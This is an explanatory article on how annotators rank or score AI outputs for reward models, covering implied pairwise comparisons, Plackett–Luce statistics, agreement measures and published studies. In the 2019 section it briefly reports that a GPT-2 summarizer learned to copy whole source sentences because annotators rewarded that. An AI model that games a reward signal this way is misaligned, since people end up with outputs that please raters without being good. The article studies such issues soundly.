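# Ranking four candidates or scoring them: annotator effort, implied comparisons and consistency in human evaluation

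## What are annotators asked to do, and where did the set of four come from?

In human evaluation of an AI system, people judge its outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, a summary of a news article or a picture made from a description. These people are called annotators (or, in some projects, labellers or raters), and most of them are paid. They judge candidates, which are several outputs that one or more systems produced for the same prompt. Developers use the judgements to find out which of two systems is better and to train the next system to produce more of what people liked.

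Annotators can give each candidate an absolute score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, or rank the candidates. Some of the projects that led to today's chatbots showed annotators four or more candidates at once and trained models on the rankings, or only on the annotator's favourite, rather than on scores. The argument for this design is that it should save work, because the annotator reads the prompt once for several candidates, and that people may judge more consistently when they compare than when they score.

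### One prompt and four answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the moon looks bigger near the horizon, and the chatbot produces four candidates:

- A: It's an illusion. In a photograph the moon is the same size wherever it stands in the sky, and researchers still argue about why people see it as larger when it is low.
- B: It's an illusion.
- C: The air near the ground works like a lens and magnifies it.
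- D: The moon is closer to you when it is rising.

An annotator who knows a little astronomy will like A best. B is correct but explains little. C and D are false because the air near the horizon slightly squashes the moon's disc, and a rising moon is a little farther away than one overhead.

In single scoring, the annotator sees the question and one candidate, types a number, and moves on to an unrelated question. Candidate A might get a 6, and candidate C might get a 3 forty tasks later, from someone who has forgotten A or from a different annotator. In joint scoring, the annotator reads the question once, sees all four candidates on one screen, and gives them 6, 5, 2 and 2. In pairwise comparison, the annotator sees A beside B and picks the better one, then A beside C, and so on, for as many of the six possible pairs as the budget allows. In ranking, the annotator puts A first, B second,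 and C and D last, tied if the project allows ties.

| Task | On the screen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | one candidate | one number |
| Joint scores | all four | four numbers |
| Pairwise comparison | two of the four | the better one |
| Ranking | all four | an order |

These tasks differ in how many candidates share a screen and in whether the annotator gives an order or a number. The two choices are nearly independent, except that annotators can score a single candidate but need at least two to rank. This exception makes a good deal of the evidence hard to interpret. A researcher who compares ranking four candidates with scoring them one at a time has changed both choices at once, and can't tell whether a gain came from seeing the candidates together or from not having to pick a number. A better test compares a ranking with four scores given on the same screen.

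Some tasks fall between ranking and scoring. A project may ask annotators to pick only the best of the four and leave the rest unordered. Or it may show them a pair and ask how much better the winner is, which rates the difference between the two candidates without scoring either one individually.

### From judgements to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards answers that earn a high reward. The model writes too many practice answers for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements. Given a prompt and a candidate answer, the reward model outputs a single number that predicts how good people will find the answer.

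So a number comes out at the end even when no annotator ever gave one. The link is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which each candidate has a hidden quality *r* and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has quality 2 and B has quality 1, annotators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training looks for qualities that make the annotators' actual choices likely. Qualities of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so the absolute level has no meaning. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

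### Three measures of consistency

Inter-annotator agreement is how often two people give the same answer to the same task. The raw percentage misleads when tasks offer different numbers of options. Two people who pick blindly from four candidates will agree a quarter of the time, and two people who pick blindly from a pair will agree half the time. The usual remedy takes the luck out:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

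The result is 0 for annotators who only guess and 1 for annotators who always agree. It would be 0.5 if two annotators shared a firm opinion on half the tasks and guessed on the rest.

Test–retest consistency is how often one annotator repeats an earlier answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of it. Participants compared two chatbot responses to a question of their own, side by side, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences ("much better") and 17 of 29 slight ones. The result for slight preferences is hard to tell from coin-tossing, and with so few pairs, the gap between strong and slight preferences could also be luck. The researchers nevertheless thought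 the slight preferences too unstable and tested their models only on the strong ones. If annotators reverse or withdraw a third of their own choices within a week, two different people are unlikely to agree with each other more often than that.

Split-half reliability measures the consistency of average scores rather than of individual answers. If twenty annotators have each scored the same hundred candidates, a researcher can divide the annotators at random into two groups of ten, calculate each candidate's average score in each group, and correlate the two lists of averages. Averaging cancels a lot of individual noise, so the correlation can be high even when annotators often disagree. The same data can have a split-half reliability of 0.9 and a corrected agreement of 0.4, so if one project reports the first measure and another reports the second, comparing the two numbers doesn't show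 which project had the better annotators.

Annotators can do well on all three measures and still be wrong. If they are all impressed by long answers, they will agree with each other, both now and a week later.

### Best of four, 2019

In language-model training, the set of four goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team, at OpenAI, worked on four tasks with GPT-2, a tiny language model by present standards. For two of the tasks, annotators supplied by the data-labelling company Scale AI read a short book excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one or the most vividly descriptive one, depending on the task. For the other two, they read a Reddit post or a news article and chose the best of four summaries. Because they picked one candidate instead of ranking all four,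 a choice of A would show that A beat B, C and D but leave the order of those three unknown.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the design, one for each of the two decisions. One reason is that more options allow a person to "amortize the cost of reading and understanding the prompt", which supports showing the candidates together. This argument is strongest for the summaries, where a source text could run to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a summary to 75 at most. It is weaker for the book excerpts, which ran to only 32 to 64 tokens, with continuations of up to 24. It doesn't favor choosing over scoring, since an annotator who has read the article once could grade four summaries as easily as choose among them.

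The other reason, given in a footnote, is that people in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Experiments on artificial tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. According to an appendix, an earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The team granted that a rating could, at best, carry more information than a choice, but found that two good annotators would often use the scale differently, so someone had to convert one person's scores to match another's. Many scores also bunched on a few values such as 7 and 8, which let careless annotators pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. And scores drifted during training because annotators adjusted to the changing model. Much of the team's complaint was that ratings made it hard to tell which annotators were doing the job well.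 The team was reporting from experience with both methods and published no figures on how large these problems were.

The reward model learned from these choices by a natural extension of Bradley–Terry. If the four candidates have rewards *r*₁ to *r*₄, the model's probability that an annotator picks candidate *b* is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

If the moon answers have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula predicts that about 61% of annotators will choose A and 22% will choose B. With two candidates, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

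Sets of four also made it easy to compare models during training. The team could put two outputs from the original model and two from the new one in each set. The annotator's choice then showed which model was ahead and was also added to the training data.

On the book excerpts, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. On the summaries, after 60,000 choices, the model had learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The team suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences because checking for them is quick and a copied sentence is rarely false. The annotators consistently preferred the wrong thing, and changing the answer format alone would probably not have corrected this.

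Ziegler and colleagues also had doubts about asking annotators to pick the best summary. Each of the four usually had a fault, such as an inaccuracy or an omission, so annotators had to weigh one fault against another, and honest people do that differently. The team wondered whether it would be better to ask what was wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are faults.

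### Four to nine, 2022

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that about 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. The rankings used for training covered some 33,000 prompts. An OpenAI summarization project in between had used comparisons of two outputs at a time. Ouyang and colleagues say briefly that they used larger sets "to speed up comparison collection". A ranking of several outputs gives a result for every pair, without the annotator having to judge each pair separately.

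Annotators first saw each output individually, beside the user's instruction. They scored its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. After rating all the outputs, they saw them together on one page and dragged them into columns from best to worst. The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. The published screenshot shows the third of eleven pages, with the clock at 5 minutes 39 seconds.

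InstructGPT's labelers scored outputs shown one at a time and ranked outputs shown together, so the project is a poor example of giving up scores for rankings. The paper gives speed as the reason for ranking large sets and does not argue that scoring tires people out. Anyone who did both jobs for every prompt had more work than someone who only scored.

The team trained the reward model on the rankings alone. They split each ranking into its implied pairs, dropped the ties, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. They kept all the pairs from one prompt together because the model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled. They used the 1-to-7 scores to evaluate finished models, for example to compare InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on public collections of language tasks.

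InstructGPT's annotators read and scored each output individually before ranking them, so some of the ranking must have been sorting those scores and breaking ties. This preparation may have improved the rankings or only made them slower, but the rankings are not evidence about people who rank without scoring first.

### Sixty per cent and seventy-three per cent

Agreement between annotators appears to have risen a good deal between 2019 and 2022. In the 2019 paper, the researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices. For InstructGPT, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, whom the team hired to check that the results held beyond the first group, agreed 77.3% of the time.

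Most of the rise is arithmetic. The 2019 figure is for a choice among four, where luck gives 25%, and the 2022 figure is for agreement on which of two outputs is better, where luck gives 50%:

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.47 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.726 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.45$$

Corrected for chance, the two are practically the same. The second InstructGPT group comes out at about 0.55.

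The comparison is less certain because InstructGPT's annotators could call two outputs equal, and the right correction for chance agreement depends on how the team counted those ties. If a tie counted as a third possible answer, annotators guessing at random would agree less than half the time, and 0.45 is too low. With three equally likely answers, it would be 0.59. If the team excluded ties, it also excluded the closest calls, and the 72.6% agreement rate describes an easier set of comparisons than the annotators faced.

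The 60% agreement was between researchers who had designed the task themselves. Agreement involving hired annotators was much lower in 2019, though Ziegler and colleagues report it inconsistently. Their main text puts agreement between authors and hired annotators at 38% on positive continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. Their appendix gives those same two figures for agreement among hired annotators, and 44% and 38% for agreement between authors and hired annotators. On either reading, the corrected values lie between about 0.17 and 0.28, well below the 0.45 for InstructGPT's contractors.

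Ranking may not explain that gap, because the two projects also differed in other ways. The 2019 annotators were freelancers who had to meet a demand for very fast turnaround, which the team later regretted, and they often chose between near-identical outputs of one small model. InstructGPT's contractors had detailed instructions, a chat room where researchers answered questions, and a screening test that included agreement with researchers' rankings. Screening probably doesn't explain the gap, though, because the second group had not taken the test and agreed slightly more.

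Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on data like this predicted the preferences of the annotators it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. Annotators agree with each other about as often.

### What developers collect now

Annotation practice has changed since GPT-2 and GPT-3, but how much is hard to establish for the leading companies. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest models is unknown. The account below relies on open datasets and on what companies choose to publish.

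In those sources the pair is the standard unit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes this to simplicity and an easy fit with models like Bradley–Terry. Annotators often also grade how much better one response is than the other. Lambert gives examples of five-point and eight-point scales from "A much better" to "B much better"; an even number of points rules out a tie. The largest recent open collections of human preferences come from NVIDIA, and one of them, HelpSteer3, has about 40,000 pairs graded from −3 to 3. When NVIDIA's researchers trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), they dropped the pairs graded 0, which left 36,000.

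It is uncertain whether asking annotators to grade the strength of their preference is worthwhile. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested the idea on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair and marked their preference as clear or slight. Using those marks improved the reward model by 0.6 percentage points on a standard test, which could easily be chance. A variant that relied on how much the annotators agreed did better, and matched ordinary training with roughly 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer a response seem to be noisier than a count of how many annotators prefer it.

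Other projects keep the question simple and put their effort into choosing and supporting the annotators. For *HPSv3* (2025), a reward model for generated images, annotators chose the better of two images, and 9 to 19 people judged each pair in the main dataset. To qualify, annotators had to match the judgments of a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had annotators compare two responses under three conditions. Their labels improved the reward model by 1.1 points when they were given guidelines and a description of the task, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models. The pair format was the same in all three conditions, so format is only one of several influences on quality.

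Sets of four are still used, but with a new justification. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 choices in which 3,603 annotators in five countries picked the best of four responses. They note that projects usually show four at most. They are interested in variety rather than reading time, because an annotator can only express a preference that some candidate satisfies. When they drew four responses from a model in the ordinary way, the set contained at least one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four responses with different values at once, the figure rose to 60%. If all four responses to a question about the moon said "it's an illusion", a reward model would learn very little about what people want to hear, however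 carefully annotators ranked them.

Researchers who use such data tend to turn it back into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 of the Community Alignment choices into 9,432 pairs by matching each chosen response with the three others in its set.

OpenAI still collects full rankings, at least for research. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 contentious prompts and explained their choices. To compare public opinion with the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to that document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal* that, after ranking, participants rated six criteria that a response might meet, such as presenting both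 sides, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). InstructGPT's annotators, by contrast, scored the responses themselves, and did so before ranking them. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three responses per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues broke these rankings into implied pairs to measure agreement, excluding ties.

Scoring has returned through criteria of this kind, which the field calls rubrics. According to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference between two answers "collapses all evaluation criteria into a single comparison", so it doesn't show what was right or wrong with either answer. With a rubric, the judge decides whether a single answer meets each criterion, and the weighted results are added up. This gives an absolute score built from many small yes-or-no judgements, which is close to what the 2019 team had wanted. The judge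 in the 2026 paper is a small language model.

Models now give many of the judgements that annotators used to give, in the same formats. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of responses to a prompt. It reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and then picks the better one. InstructGPT's annotators also scored responses before ranking them, but a model can judge far more responses than contractors could.

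People then often check the results. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics, and fixed rules or a language model scored the answers. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed clearly and kept a pair only if an annotator preferred the higher-scoring answer. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, the preferred report is likewise the one with the highest machine-made score. Three annotators with doctorates independently ranked the reports for each task, and where their rankings differed, they discussed them until they agreed on one. Both procedures should remove mistakes, but they also remove disagreements, so the final labels can't be used to measure how consistently the annotators judged.

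## How many comparisons does a ranking of four contain, and what are they worth?

If an annotator ranks the moon answers A, B, C, D without ties, the ranking contains six pairwise results: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. In a set of *K* candidates, each one meets *K* − 1 others. Multiplying *K* by *K* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of implied pairs is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

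A ranking of four candidates implies 6 pairs, a ranking of five implies 10, and a ranking of nine implies 36. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings of four to nine outputs must therefore have implied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped the ties.

A ranking of four implies six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine implies 36, but these comparisons overlap a great deal. Under the usual statistical model, the six are worth a little less than four separate comparisons, and the 36 are worth about twelve.

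### Three results fix the other three

Once the annotator has put A above B, B above C and C above D, the other three results follow without direct comparisons.

An annotator who answers six separate pairwise questions, each with two possible answers, can produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

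The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Six separate comparisons can provide up to 6 bits, while a ranking of four provides at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6. For nine candidates, the figures are 36 and 18.5 bits, so counting pairs overstates the information in a ranking by more as the set grows. Choosing the best of four, as in the 2019 experiments with GPT-2, provides at most 2 bits. These are all upper limits, and a ranking provides very little information if it only confirms what everyone can already see, such as that A is best and D is worst.

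A ranking can't contain a cycle, so its internal consistency is not evidence that the annotator was careful, or that ranking makes people more consistent. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six separate pairs would produce a cycle in 40 of the 64 possible outcomes, which a researcher could detect. If the same person ranked the four candidates at random, the result would always be consistent. To learn about carefulness or consistency, a project has to show the same set to the annotator again, or show it to someone else.

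A ranking also can't record cyclic preferences, even when an annotator really has them. An annotator might prefer summary A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. Losing this information matters little for training a reward model that gives each candidate a single score, because such a model couldn't represent the cycle anyway.

### The probability of a whole ranking

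The formulas are easier to read if each candidate has a strength *w* = e^*r*, where *r* is the hidden quality from the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry then becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

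$$P(A > B > C > D) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D} \times \frac{w_B}{w_B + w_C + w_D} \times \frac{w_C}{w_C + w_D}$$

If A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probability of this order is

$$\frac{4}{10} \times \frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.133$$

Multiplying the six Bradley–Terry probabilities as if the pairs were independent gives a lower figure:

$$\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.091$$

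That is the chance that six independent comparisons would all agree with this order. Independent comparisons can also form cycles, and with these strengths they would do so 51% of the time. Plackett–Luce assigns cycles zero probability and divides all the probability among the 24 orders.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the same model in a way that explains the dependence. The annotator forms an impression of each candidate, equal to its hidden quality plus a random error, and sorts the candidates by impression. The errors must follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. A's single error affects all three of its pairs, so if the annotator overrates A, A will tend to win all of them. In the example, A beats C in 67% of all rankings but in 78% of the rankings where it also beats B. Two pairs with no candidate in common, such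 as A–B and C–D, are independent under the model.

Each implied pair, taken on its own, still follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, though. Over many rankings, A will rank above B in four out of seven, whichever other candidates are in the set. This is why splitting rankings into pairs can make sense.

### What a ranking is worth in separate comparisons

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For choices of this kind, a candidate with probability *p* of being picked contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the total. Suppose all the candidates are equally good. In a pairwise comparison, each candidate has a probability of 1/2, so the total is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. In a choice of the best of four, each has a probability of 1/4, so the total is 4 × 3/16 = 3/4. Picking the best of four therefore gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons.

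By the same calculation, picking the best of three is worth 1.33 comparisons, and picking the better of two is worth 1. A full ranking of four consists of all three choices, so it is worth 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83 independent comparisons. A researcher who splits the ranking into six equally weighted pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model loses a little of this information.

| Set size | Implied pairs | Most bits in a ranking | Worth of a ranking kept whole | Worth of a ranking split into pairs | Worth of the best candidate only |
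|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

The last three columns use as their unit one independent pairwise comparison between equally good candidates, and the values would change somewhat if the candidates differed greatly in quality. The worth of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of pairs it implies grows roughly with the square of that number. The worth of picking only the best candidate hardly grows, and would be less than two comparisons even with a thousand candidates.

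This assumes that the Plackett–Luce model describes people correctly and that they judge nine candidates as well as they judge two. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to doubt the model. It proves that larger sets reduce the number of questions a learner has to ask, but warns that this might be "an artifact of the PL model". Under the model, ranking a set with two copies of A and two copies of B would yield two independent verdicts on A against B, but a real annotator would notice the copies and decide only once.

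Real sets don't contain duplicates, but the same problem can arise without them. If an annotator misreads the prompt, all six implied pairs will be wrong for the same reason. Six annotators making one comparison each wouldn't share that mistake, so 3.8 is probably too high for a ranking by one person.

### What went wrong when InstructGPT's pairs were shuffled

Ouyang and colleagues found that this overlap caused overfitting. When they shuffled the implied pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model fitted the training examples too closely after a single training pass and did worse on new ones.

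They attribute this to how often each candidate appears. Each candidate is in three pairs in a ranking of four, and in eight pairs in a ranking of nine. If each pair is a separate training example, the model may be updated on the same text up to eight times in a single pass through the data. Reward models like this one tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The reward model scores each candidate once, the loss for every pair is computed from those scores, and the model is updated once on all the pairs together. This also takes much less compute, because the model doesn't reprocess an answer for each pair it belongs to. They report that the reward model no longer overfitted and did much better on held-out data.

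Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one prompt with *K* ranked candidates, it is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

*r_i* and *r_j* are the reward model's scores for two candidates, and the sum runs over every pair in which the annotator ranked *i* above *j*. The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-ranked candidate wins. The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs, and the total loss is the average of this result over all prompts. If the model scores the higher-ranked candidate one point above the other, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If it scores the higher-ranked candidate one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31.

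The fix stopped the model from learning the same text over and over, but the loss still adds up the six pairs as if they were independent. This amounts to using the 0.091 from the example instead of the 0.133.

Dividing by the number of pairs also gives every ranking the same total weight, so a pair from a ranking of nine counts for a sixth as much as a pair from a ranking of four. This keeps the largest sets from dominating training. But according to the table, a ranking of nine holds about three times as much information as a ranking of four. Equal weights make sense only if annotators rank nine candidates much less carefully, or if their errors are widely shared within a set.

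### Splitting a full ranking costs little

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to train on rankings. One fits the Plackett–Luce model to each whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, as InstructGPT's developers did. The second method uses the wrong probability for a ranking, so it might also give the wrong answer.

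Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a simplified reward model that scores an answer by multiplying its fixed features by unknown weights and adding up the results. They proved that the weights can be estimated from whole rankings or from the pairs those rankings imply, provided that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and rank every candidate. Both estimates converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, the estimates from whole rankings have a lower variance.

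They checked this in a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings of either four or nine candidates. The error shrank with more rankings under both methods, but it was smaller when the rankings stayed whole, and the gap was wider for nine candidates than for four. This matches the table, where splitting loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine.

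In *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Han and Xu (2023) measured the loss from splitting rankings. In one simulation, 200 objects of fairly similar quality appeared in about 5,800 rankings of five. The standard deviation of an estimated quality was 0.146 with whole rankings and 0.153 with split ones. Variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a project that splits its rankings would need about (0.153/0.146)² ≈ 1.10 times as many to reach the same precision. In another simulation, with sets of three to seven, the split rankings had the smaller maximum error in about one run out of five.

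Discarding part of the ranking increased the standard deviation far more, to 0.196 when Han and Xu used only the top two places and to 0.279 when they used only the winner. For the same precision, a project that asks for the best of five would need about 3.7 times as many answers as one that asks for a full ranking. The full ranking would therefore save annotator time if it takes less than about 3.7 times as long as choosing the best.

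Khetan and Oh found that weighting the pairs recovers most of what is lost when a ranking is split up. They weight each pair by one over the number of candidates ranked below its winner. If a ranking of four is A, B, C, D from best to worst, A's three wins get a weight of 1/3 each, B's two wins get 1/2 each, and C's win over D gets 1. The weights add up to three, the number of choices the annotator made. In their simulations, which used lists of the top places in sets of 128, these weighted pairs did as well as the full Plackett–Luce model and better than equally weighted pairs.

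### Splitting an incomplete ranking can mislead

Khetan and Oh also show that splitting rankings into pairs can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that the estimate stays wrong however much data is collected. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who assumed complete rankings, because the inconsistency arises when annotators leave part of the order unspecified.

In best–worst scaling, an annotator marks only the best and the worst of the four candidates. If A is best and D is worst, five of the six pairs are settled and only B against C is missing. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the settled pairs introduces a bias, because the rankings in which B and C both land in the middle are not a random sample. If A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, B beats C in 60% of all rankings, but in only 57% of those where both are in the middle and their order goes unrecorded. B beats C in 61% of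 the remaining rankings, so a model trained on them will slightly exaggerate the difference between the two, however many annotators are hired.

In this example the error is small and stretches the distances between candidates without changing their order. It could be larger in big sets where most of the order is missing. Khetan and Oh simulated sets of 128 items in which only eight positions were known. The error of their method kept shrinking in proportion to the number of rankings, but a naive method that picked pairs at random and weighted them equally was inconsistent. With little data, the naive method could still be more accurate because its estimates varied less.

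The remedy is a rule about which pairs to use, based on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues. A candidate's wins count only if its position relative to every other candidate in the set is known. If it qualifies, its wins over all the candidates below it must count equally. In a complete ranking every candidate qualifies, so all six pairs are safe. The rule gives different results for incomplete answers:

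| Answer | Pairs it settles | Pairs the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| A first, the rest open | 3 | 3 |
| A first, D last, B and C open | 5 | 3 |
| A, then B, with C and D tied | 5 | 5 |
| A and B tied, then C, then D | 5 | 1 |

A choice of the best candidate passes. This supports the way *From Preference Data to Personalization* turns each best-of-four choice from Community Alignment into three pairs. Best–worst answers don't pass unless we drop B's and C's wins over D, which would discard the annotator's choice of the worst candidate.

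With only four candidates, it is better to add up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the answer. Two orders fit "A best, D worst", with probabilities of 0.133 and 0.100, so the answer has a probability of 0.233. A researcher can train on that probability directly without losing any information from the answer. Khetan and Oh needed a shortcut because the number of orders grows very quickly with the size of the set, but four candidates have at most 24.

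Ties are harder to handle. Under the rule, dropping a tied pair does no harm when the tie is at the bottom, but a tie at the top leaves only one of the five remaining pairs usable. However, the theory assumes that the researcher decides in advance which positions to leave open. Annotators who are free to declare ties make that choice themselves, and presumably tie the candidates that seem closest. Khetan and Oh leave that case to future work.

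The proof by Zhu and colleagues therefore doesn't cover InstructGPT's training data, from which the team had dropped the tied pairs. By analogy with best–worst answers, dropping the closest comparisons probably made the reward model somewhat overconfident about the remaining differences, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### How error falls as sets grow

When a project uses rankings to compare many systems or items, each annotator sees only a few of them, and the sets must overlap enough to put everything on one scale. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) show that assigning items to annotators at random is close to the best plan. They also show that the error comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method could guarantee, whether the rankings are analysed whole or split into pairs. These bounds ignore constant factors,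 so they are too coarse to show a difference of 6% or 10%.

In Khetan and Oh's bounds for complete rankings, the average squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rankings times *K* − 1, where *K* is the set size. A ranking of four therefore counts as three choices and a ranking of nine as eight. These figures are lower than the 3.8 and 12.3 in the earlier table because they count choices without weighting them by how much each is worth, but the benefit again grows with the number of candidates, not the number of pairs. Replacing each pairwise comparison with a ranking of four would cut the typical error, which is the square root of the squared error, by a factor of about 1.7.

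A similar rule holds when the aim is to find the single best item. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) proves that asking for the top *m* places in order, instead of only the winner, can reduce the number of questions by a factor of about *m*. In a set of four, the top three places determine the fourth, so full rankings would need about a third as many questions as best-of-four choices.

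For reward models, the theory was slower to show any benefit from longer rankings. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for whole rankings gets worse as *K* increases, while their bound for rankings split into pairs doesn't depend on *K*. They attribute this to a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), later work by Lee, Yi and Oh proves that longer rankings help if the learner chooses informative sets. The same work found that splitting rankings into pairs can be faster and give better results in practice than fitting Plackett–Luce.

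### A test on robot arms

Katkuri and colleagues compared the methods directly, but their annotator was GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images. The model ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by how far its task had progressed. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the arm. In each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna answered four questions. Each question involved comparing two pictures or ranking three, four or five, depending on the condition.

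These are the average success rates at the end of training for rankings of four and for pairs:

| Task | Rankings of four, kept whole | Rankings of four, split into pairs | One pair per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| Close a door | 48% | 52% | 39% |
| Press a button | 41% | 45% | 38% |

Keeping the rankings whole made no clear difference, but each figure averages only five runs, with standard errors of up to 20 points, so the test could have missed quite large differences. One of the nine comparisons between whole and split rankings favored whole rankings at the usual significance threshold. With sets of five, the arm pressed the button in 26% of attempts with whole rankings and 7% with split ones. The researchers present this as a sign that whole rankings can help, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. With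 nine comparisons, the chance of at least one such result by luck alone is more than a third.

In the last column, the arm did about as well on the drawer task with pairwise questions as with rankings of four, even though the rankings supplied 24 implied pairs per round and the pairwise questions supplied four. The apparent gains from ranking on the other two tasks are well within the noise. Either the extra pairs added little, or five runs were too few to detect their effect.

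Asking fewer questions seemed to matter more. When the image model ranked only one set of three per round, the arm opened the drawer 49% of the time with whole rankings and 55% with split ones, compared with 89% for four separate pairs. Even the gap between whole rankings and pairs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.093). One ranking of three implies three pairs but is worth only about 2.3 independent comparisons, so the four pairs provided more information as well as more comparisons.

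## Why are absolute scores hard to compare between people and over time?

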